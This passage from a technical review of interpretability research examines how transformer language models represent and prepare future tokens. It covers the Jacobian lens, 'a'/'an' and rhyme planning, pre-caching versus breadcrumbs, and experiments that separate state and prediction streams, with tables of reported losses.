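A lens built only from each position's effect on itself kept 91% of the concept score. A concept in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is preparing a distant token, since the same direction may mainly affect the next one. A lens built without those same-position effects still kept 80%, so the two sources of information overlap heavily. Yan and colleagues had hoped this comparison would separate next-token prediction from concepts, and they describe their work as unfinished.

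The invited *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers later tokens more important. By its reading of the original comparisons on Sonnet 4.5, versions restricted to a single token only slightly outperformed the logit lens, and most of the advantage came from including later tokens. The two results come from different models and scores, so neither establishes how much later positions contribute in general.

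The size of a Jacobian also doesn't determine how much it contributes to an average, because large effects can cancel. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this the centre of their account. For a direction v of length 1, they write the strength of the lens's response as

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρτ(v) · ρc(v).

Here, a is the average size of the effect, ρτ measures how well the effects at different later positions agree, and ρc measures how well the effects in different texts agree. Both ρτ and ρc lie between 0 and 1. If a nudge changes the final state by +1 at each of four later positions, ρτ is 1. If it changes the state by +1, −1, +1 and −1, the effects are just as large but ρτ is 0.

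The lens thus picks up content with a lasting and consistent influence, such as the topic of a document, more readily than a plan to write one particular word at one particular place. A plan with an effect of size 1 at only one of 50 later positions averages to 0.02, while a topic with an effect of just 0.1 at all 50 averages to 0.1. This bias probably accounts for some of the persistence of concepts in the middle range, but it is the same kind of bias at every depth, so it can't by itself explain why persistence starts near 38%.

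In four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions did. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the theory also predicted which hidden variables the lens would rank first. But Ostrow and colleagues tested only one layer and one range of distances in the open models. Their formula also starts at the first later position, so it leaves out a position's effect on its own output, which was prominent in Qwen3-8B.

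They also dispute an argument by Yan and colleagues that the averaged Jacobian is close to the best linear predictor of the average final state from t onwards. The two are equal if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, but real hidden states have a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so the equality is a poor guide to real models. Yan and colleagues derive an error term for non-Gaussian states and find that the error grows towards the early layers, which would help explain the noise there.

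On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens, the simpler method it was meant to improve on. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. For tokens one to five places ahead, the Jacobian lens was about 8 to 9 nats worse in the small model. In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats one place ahead to 7.3 nats five places ahead. Refitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the results for the small model.

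The next-token result is less damaging than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that their lens matches the next token less well than the logit lens does in most layers of Sonnet 4.5. They consider this desirable because they want the lens to show intermediate concepts, not early copies of the output. That defence doesn't apply to later tokens, but the lens is meant to show what a state would encourage in an average text, so it need not give calibrated probabilities for what follows in a particular one. The GPT-2 test also didn't check whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

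Replication went better on a larger model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, including the recovery of intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts. However, the depth ranges were less distinct, and the results on arithmetic and poetry did not replicate. The review suggests that experimental error or the model's weaker abilities may be the reason. In questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate, so these questions gave little evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

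### Choosing "a" or "an"

To show that a model uses a later token, researchers need a case in which that token changes an earlier choice. English articles are one such case, because a model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an". The word at t+2 determines the right token at t+1.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an" in three models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. The choice depends on the next word's sound, not its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of words whose spelling and sound agree, then tested it on the exceptions. It classified all 41 correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a new classifier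 did no better than chance in cross-validation, so the distinction seems to lie along a single direction.

They then made up words that no model had seen, by sampling artificial embeddings and setting each one's position along this direction. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the made-up word into English, starting from "I saw". As the embedding moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models' preferred article changed from "a" to "an". The models couldn't have memorised an article for these words, so they must have used the sound feature of a word they had not yet written.

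Kim and Lee also applied Future Lens where the model chooses the article. They conclude that the state there contains a forecast of the coming word, and that the model takes the sound feature from this forecast. This links the later token that can be read from the state to the choice of the next one, which the original Future Lens experiments did not do.

In a translation, the prompt already contains the coming word in another language. Hanna and Ameisen set a harder task in which the model has to work the word out, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They call this planning only if the model has an internal representation that causes it to produce both the later word and a context that fits that word. By this standard, a record of "Austin" at the token "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably doesn't count. It may help the model write "Austin" later,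 but the model can predict "is" without it.

Of five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly predicted "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always predicted the more common "a". The researchers examined the models using transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. They found that features for words such as "accountant" were active before the article.

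Switching these features off made "an" less likely in examples a model had got right. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely in examples a model had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where the right article was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, because its output vector resembles the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, including some that promote the right article.

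The models also planned in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where "is 1" is hardly a single word. This counts against the objection that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. In these sentences too, models below 14 billion parameters could often work out the number but failed to use it when choosing the earlier verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

### Rhymes and longer plans

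In all these tasks, the planned word comes only one place after the next token. Rhymes test planning over longer distances, because a poet has to make the whole line lead to its last word. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before it wrote this line, and when the researchers intervened on such features, both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it changed.

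The Jacobian lens gave a similar result in Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night," the readout at the start of the second line included "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" in the hidden states, the line ended in "morning light", and the model preferred "morning" to "coming" before it reached the rhyme. The swap's effect on this earlier word wouldn't be explained by a decoder guessing "fight" from "night" and "soldier" alone, even though such a guess is possible.

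In these two couplets, the planned word comes six or seven words after the start of the line. But the swap doesn't show that the plan shapes every word in between. "Prepared to face the" suits either ending, and the clearest effect was on the word just before the rhyme.

Such planning doesn't seem to be general. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models 985 opening lines to complete. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they showed little sign of choosing the preceding words to fit it. A model can produce many acceptable couplets by writing a plausible line and settling on a rhyming word near the end, so rhyming alone is weak evidence of how far ahead it plans.

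When the researchers instead steered the Qwen3 models towards a chosen word in prose, the models did adapt some of the preceding text to it, and larger models did this more. The ability to produce the chosen word developed faster than the ability to prepare for it. Because the researchers supplied the word, the experiment shows that the models can adapt text to a later word, but not how often they select one without steering.

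## Keeping the past for later positions while predicting the next token

A model that prepares for a rhyme stores information at one position for use several positions later. Most of what it has to store is more ordinary, such as the current token and the one before it. In "She poured the tea into a cup", the hidden state at "tea" has to predict "into" (its prediction role). It also supplies keys and values that let the hidden state at "a" use the fact that the drink was tea (its state role). Removing information about "tea" from its hidden state may help the model predict "into" but make "cup" harder to predict later.

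The key-value cache only partly resolves this conflict. If layer 10 clears "tea" from the state, the keys and values for layers 1 to 10 still contain it, because the model computed them before layer 10 cleared it. But attention in layer 20 uses only keys and values computed from the states after layer 19. If the model can't use the state over "a" to look for the drink until layer 20, the state over "tea" must still contain the word after layer 19.

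Without such a cache, the two roles can need very different amounts of memory. In *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) study machines that compress the whole past into one fixed-size state. Storing the number of ones among the last 1,000 bits takes about 10 bits. But to keep that count current, the machine must subtract each bit as it leaves the window, so it has to remember something about the bits themselves. Feng and Meng prove that, for one random source, tracking the count to a fixed accuracy takes memory proportional to the length of the window. The theorem doesn't apply to a transformer, because it can look up the old bit at the position where it occurred, but a hidden state that is sufficient for the current prediction can still lack information needed for a later one.

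### The two parts of the gradient

Monea and colleagues show how both roles enter training. Write loss(t) for the next-token loss at position t, and ∇ₜ for the gradient with respect to the weights as position t uses them. Apart from a constant factor,

∇ₜ total loss = ∇ₜ loss(t) + Σ ∇ₜ loss(j), summed over all j > t.

The first term trains position t to make its own prediction, and the sum trains it to produce keys and values that improve later predictions. Losses from earlier positions don't appear because those positions can't read position t. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the actual update adds up these gradients over all positions.

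Suppose a weight in a middle layer controls how much of "tea" the state keeps, and that raising it increases the loss on "into" at a rate of 0.02 and lowers the loss on "cup" at a rate of 0.05. The total is −0.03, so training raises the weight even though the prediction at "tea" gets worse. At the output of the last layer, only the 0.02 remains because no later position reads that output, so training favours dropping "tea". Just below the top, later positions have only a few layers left to read the state, so training probably favours keeping old content only weakly there too. The Jacobian lens averages over effects on the next token and on later ones, so its readouts don't separate the two roles.

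### Why copying needs the previous token

Suppose a text mentions "Clarissa Dalloway" and "Clarissa" appears again later. To predict "Dalloway" next, the model has to retrieve the word that followed "Clarissa" the first time. Attention can't search for that word directly, because the embedding of "Dalloway" contains no record of the word before it.

Two attention heads in different layers can solve the problem together. In a lower layer, a previous-token head at the first "Dalloway" attends one position back and records that the previous token was "Clarissa". In a higher layer, an induction head at the second "Clarissa" forms a query for positions with that record. The query matches the key at "Dalloway", and the head copies "Dalloway" into the prediction.

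The record probably does little to predict the word after the first "Dalloway". It is mainly useful if the name returns, and it must survive in the hidden state up to the layer where the induction head reads it. This explains why removing previous-token heads from Kim's ordinary transformer raised the loss so much on tokens that the model could have copied.

### Prepared in advance or merely reused

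A state can help later positions without conflicting with next-token prediction. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two cases. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the prediction there but useful later, which takes capacity away from predicting the next token. With breadcrumbs, the features that help the current prediction also help later ones, so they take no extra capacity.

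To measure pre-caching, they trained models without the second part of the gradient. In this "myopic" training, later positions still read earlier states, but their losses no longer shape those states. The resulting rise in loss shows how much the model gains from pre-caching.

Two-layer transformers learned to prepare for later positions on an artificial task that requires it. Each position receives a random number x. With probability p, its target is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten positions before it; otherwise, its target is its own x. A position never needs sin(10x) for its own x, but a later position would struggle to compute ten sines in one layer. With p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Even so, linear probes found the sine for each position in its state after the first layer. After division by p, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's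 was 1.10, little better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero.

Ordinary text required much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| New model reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |
| No access to other positions | 5.33 |

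Access to other positions lowered the loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05 nats. The myopic model achieved 1.93 nats of this reduction, or 94%, so at this size later positions rely mostly on breadcrumbs. The new model in the third row could use all its computation to predict the next token, because the ordinary model had already supplied the states for the past. Its loss was only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, so having to provide states for later positions barely worsened the ordinary model's predictions. The effect might be larger on longer texts, since more later positions would use each state.

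Among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. But myopic training started from finished checkpoints and used only 10 million short sequences, so the larger models may just have had more pre-caching to unlearn.

### Features that look useless for the next token

A state can also contain features its own prediction doesn't need because the weights that compute a feature useful at one position also run at every other position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They split the training gradient into the part that passes through a chosen state to its own prediction, the part that passes through it to later predictions, and the part that doesn't pass through it.

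In one of their tests, two-layer models read a run of random tokens, then predicted the tokens that had most often followed "A" in that run. During the run, knowing that the previous token was "A" can't improve the next prediction. Probes had the most trouble reading this fact from models trained with neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing, and allowing either one made it easier to read. But no model learned the task without pre-caching. Circuit sharing can therefore leave a trace of the previous token, but training still required the signal from later losses to build a circuit that uses it.

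Rofin and colleagues also studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, and others don't. They retrained the model and added up how much each part of the gradient contributed to the model's record of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive values mean that part of the gradient helped the record form.

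| Source of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own prediction | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions (pre-caching) | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that don't matter yet, shared weights contributed most, and the state's own prediction contributed nothing measurable. Probes recovered these squares less accurately than the others, and the difference grew with depth. This fits the idea that upper layers mainly compute the next prediction.

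On simple children's stories, tiny language models had a loss of 3.29 nats with myopic training and 2.53 without. The gap of 0.76 nats is six times the one in GPT-2, a larger model, which seems to contradict the finding that pre-caching grows with scale. But much of the larger gap may be due to the two studies blocking different gradients. In the GPT-2 experiment, later losses could still train the matrices that turn past states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient after that step, so those matrices could learn only from each position's attention to itself.

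Some features did not depend on later losses. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, pre-caching contributed mainly to a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers switched off individual features and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features with relatively large effects on later predictions contributed less to these maps, which suggests that most readable information about future tokens consists of breadcrumbs, or by-products of predicting the next token. The maps can miss preparation for later positions, because a record that the previous token was "Clarissa" can help a later position without identifying any future token.

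### Separate streams for state and prediction

If the two roles compete, separating them should lower the loss. Monea and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra slot after every token, creating two streams that use the same weights. The token's own slot belongs to the state stream. All later positions can read its keys and values, but it makes no prediction. The extra slot belongs to the prediction stream and predicts the next token. It starts from the same learned vector at every position and gathers information through attention. The model discards the extra slot's keys and values after 64 positions.

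The design adds computation, so the researchers trained two controls. "Double memory" keeps the keys and values of both slots permanently. "Delayed state" keeps only those of the extra slot, so it has as much computation as the separated model, but the same slot stores context and predicts. All models trained on 20 billion tokens, with these validation losses in nats:

| Parameters | Ordinary | Double memory | Delayed state | Separate streams |
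|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separated model had the lowest loss at every size, and its lead over the ordinary transformer grew from 0.042 to 0.068 nats. Average accuracy on five standard tasks rose by 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points.

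However, delayed state alone achieves half of the gain in the smallest model and 71% in the largest. Separation adds about 0.02 nats at every size, so the growing lead seems to come from the extra computation rather than from a conflict between the roles that worsens with scale. Wu and colleagues' model also gained about 0.02 nats when it could leave the state role to another model, but the experiments differ too much for the agreement to mean much.

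Most of the results come from single training runs. In a comparison with three runs per design, at 131 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, the separated model beat the delayed-state model by 0.015 nats and the double-memory model by 0.016. Both differences were statistically significant.

The gradients also divided between the streams as intended. For each slot, Monea and colleagues measured the ratio of the gradient from a later loss to the gradient from the loss at the slot's own position. This ratio was higher in the state stream, and lower in the prediction stream, than in an ordinary transformer. The separated model also relied more on its stored states than delayed state did. Limiting the lasting memory to the latest 64 positions hurt the separated model 1.4 to 2.2 times as much.

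With an extra slot for every token, training takes 1.72 to 1.97 times as much computation per token. At equal total computation, ordinary transformers do better up to about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Above that, the separated models do better, with a loss 0.020 nats lower at the largest budget tested. Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, avoid most of the extra computation by using a prediction stream that writes no keys or values and needs no extra positions. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.02 to 0.03 nats.

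### What each stream keeps

Shared weights make it hard to tell which attention heads serve which role. Kim therefore gave each role its own stack of layers, or tower. The state tower processes the text but makes no predictions. The prediction tower starts from its own embedding of the current token. Its layers read from the state tower at the current and earlier positions, but they never read from the prediction tower at other positions or write to the state tower. In the Two-tower design, each prediction layer reads the state layer at the same depth. In the Sequential design, every prediction layer reads the top layer of the state tower.

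Linear probes then measured how well the previous token can be predicted from each hidden state. For comparison, predicting the previous token from the current token alone, based on how often one token precedes another, gives a loss of 5.24 nats.

| Hidden state | Previous-token loss (nats) | Improvement on the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, layer 10 of 12 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary transformer, layer 12 | 3.98 | 1.26 |
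| Sequential, state layer 12 | 2.03 | 3.21 |
| Sequential, prediction layer 4 | 3.44 | 1.80 |
| Sequential, prediction layer 12 | 4.45 | 0.79 |

Each difference in loss is also a difference in the lower bound on information, though some of the difference may reflect recoding. The bound for the top state is 1.95 nats (2.8 bits) higher than for the top of the ordinary transformer and 2.42 nats (3.5 bits) higher than for the top of the prediction tower. The bound applies to a slightly coarser variable than the exact token, because the probes distinguish 8,192 common tokens and treat all others as one class.

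The next token, by contrast, is easier to read at the top of the prediction tower. Across the separated designs, probes for it had losses of 3.5 to 3.7 nats there and 4.8 to 5.4 at the top of the state stream, which is close to what the current token alone would allow. A stack of layers can therefore keep the previous token readable to the top when it doesn't have to predict the next one. This is some of the best evidence that forming the prediction causes the fading, although the towers also differ in what they read.

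Information about the previous token doesn't seem to disappear just because no later computation uses it. In the design of Monea and colleagues, nothing uses the top of the state stream, yet Kim's probes for the previous token had a loss of only 2.70 nats there. The state stream doesn't have to form a prediction, so training doesn't push it to discard that information. In the same model's prediction stream, the loss rose from 1.28 nats after the first layer to 4.29 after the last.

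The two roles could also explain the abrupt change in the ordinary transformer. Until layer 10, its states still have to provide information to later positions, so the previous token stays readable. In the last two layers, later positions need the states less and less, so the states can be used for prediction instead. The prediction tower never has to provide information to later positions, so it can lose the previous token gradually. Llama models complicate this explanation, because their probe accuracy falls gradually through all the layers.

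Kim also probed untrained models and could recover the previous token much less well from their top states, with a loss of about 7.1 nats, so training makes that token readable there. The current token became harder to read with depth even before training. Random layer outputs are evidently enough to obscure it, as dilution would predict, so learning need not explain all of its fading.

### Which heads do the copying

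In copying, attention heads in the state towers mostly recorded earlier tokens, while those in the prediction towers mostly searched that record, though the division wasn't strict. In the state towers, the head most focused on the previous token gave it 71% to 89% of its attention, compared with 17% to 39% in the prediction towers. Prediction heads attended more to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. On average, they gave those positions 4.4 to 5.2 times as much attention as uniform attention would, compared with 2.1 to 3.5 times for state heads.

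To test whether predictions depend on this record, Kim removed the three state heads that attend most to the previous token. In Sequential with six layers per tower, this raised the loss on copyable tokens by 0.202 nats, while removing control heads raised it by 0.007. With twelve layers per tower, the increases were 0.137 and 0.010. In the separated designs, the loss rose 1.9 to 3.0 times as much on copyable tokens as on tokens in general. But only the larger Sequential model passed every statistical comparison with other groups of heads in both training runs.

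Activation patching gave more direct evidence. Kim repeated a 256-token passage and altered the first copy so that the model would copy the wrong token in the second. Restoring the original output of a single previous-token head recovered 23% to 50% of the lost preference for the right token in the Sequential models. Substituting outputs from unrelated examples recovered almost nothing. In the Two-tower models, recovery ranged from 9% to 37%, so the record is probably less concentrated in one head.

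### Letting prediction read the finished state

Kim then tested which stored states the predictions need. Restricting the prediction stream to the nearest 64 positions raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.40 nats, and restricting every layer of the ordinary transformer the same way raised it by 0.36. In the larger Two-tower model, prediction worsened 2.5 to 5.4 times as much when it could read only the early state layers as when it could read only the late ones.

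In Two-tower, only the last prediction layer has access to the finished state, while in Sequential all of them do. With six layers per tower, Sequential reached a loss of 2.801 nats, compared with 2.838 for Two-tower and 2.865 for an ordinary 12-layer transformer with the same computation and the same number of non-embedding parameters. With twelve layers per tower, Sequential reached 2.702, compared with 2.733 for Two-tower and 2.756 for a 24-layer transformer.

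The prediction layers also did better when they started from a fresh vector. Starting them from the final state, as an ordinary transformer in effect does, raised the loss by 0.025 nats. A fresh vector may help because it has no old content to clear away. Starting every prediction from the same learned vector, instead of the current token's embedding, gave about the same loss (2.805 nats), so the prediction layers can get the current token from the state tower.

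The prediction also formed earlier in Sequential. In the larger models, probes for the next token reached a loss of 4.5 nats at prediction layer 5, compared with layer 8 in Two-tower. The depth at which a prediction becomes readable therefore depends partly on how much other layers have already processed the states it draws on.

Better copying explains only a small part of the advantage over Two-tower. Copyable tokens made up 19% of the text but contributed 8% to 14% of the improvement. More than half of the improvement came from tokens that had not yet occurred in the document. Lower loss also did not always bring better recall. After extra training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the smaller Sequential model found a hidden five-digit number in 15% of cases at that length, while the ordinary transformer found it in 28%.

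### How little the upper layers need earlier positions

If upper layers hardly read the states of earlier positions, those states can lose old content in these layers with little harm. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how much upper layers depend on these states in four ordinary models, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, without retraining them. In one test, they froze the states of all earlier positions after a given layer, so that every higher layer read the same states. In another, they replaced those states with random vectors of the same length.

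On questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", the models did about as well as usual when freezing began halfway up the layers. Random vectors did no harm in about the top 30% of the layers. When the researchers replaced the state over "Italy" with the state over "France" from another prompt, the models answered "Paris" if the swap was below roughly the top third of the layers and "Rome" if it was higher. By that depth, later positions evidently already contained the name of the country.

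Other tasks depended more on the upper layers. On questions about a given paragraph, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only when freezing began after layer 30. On sums of one-digit numbers, a mathematical model tolerated freezing from about the middle layer, but tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers. Skipping attention from any given layer upwards reduced its accuracy on these sums to chance. Upper layers can thus depend on earlier positions even when states from the middle layers work as well as those from later layers.

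These results are compatible with Kim's finding that predictions depend most on late state layers, because the top of a Sequential state tower corresponds better to the middle of an ordinary transformer than to its top. With six layers per tower, all six prediction layers read states that no longer change, much as the upper half of a frozen model does. In both studies, then, states can be ready for later positions after about half the layers.

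The tests with random vectors are harder to compare because they used different measures. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz scored whether an answer was right or how closely a summary matched a reference, while Kim measured the loss on every token of ordinary text, which detects smaller changes. Measuring the loss of the frozen and randomised models would show how much information their upper layers still take from earlier positions.

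### What happens in larger models

Results differ on whether the benefit of separation grows or shrinks with model size. Monea and colleagues found that the advantage over the ordinary transformer grew with size up to 1.7 billion parameters. In Kim's experiments, Sequential's advantage shrank from 0.079 nats at 27 million non-embedding parameters to 0.042 at 327 million.

A difference in design may explain this. Sequential divides its layers between two towers, while the design of Monea and colleagues runs both streams through the full stack, which takes nearly twice the computation. Kim attributes about two-thirds of the narrowing above 92 million parameters to this division and to reading only the top state. At 327 million parameters, the design of Monea and colleagues led by 0.028 nats after the same number of tokens, but Sequential led by about 0.025 nats when both were trained with the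 same amount of computation.

Both studies used text only from FineWeb-Edu, and Kim did not tune the learning rate for each model. Monea and colleagues trained their largest model on 20 billion tokens, fewer than the 34 billion recommended for its size. Neither study tests whether an ordinary transformer might learn to combine the two roles better with more training, or whether larger models might have enough dimensions to keep them apart within one hidden state.

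It is also unclear whether large ordinary transformers drop the previous token as late as the small one did. The abrupt rise in probe loss comes from a 12-layer model, and at 327 million parameters Kim probed only Sequential. Measuring probe loss, rather than accuracy, at every layer of a model such as Llama-2-7b would show whether the previous token also stays readable until just below the top.
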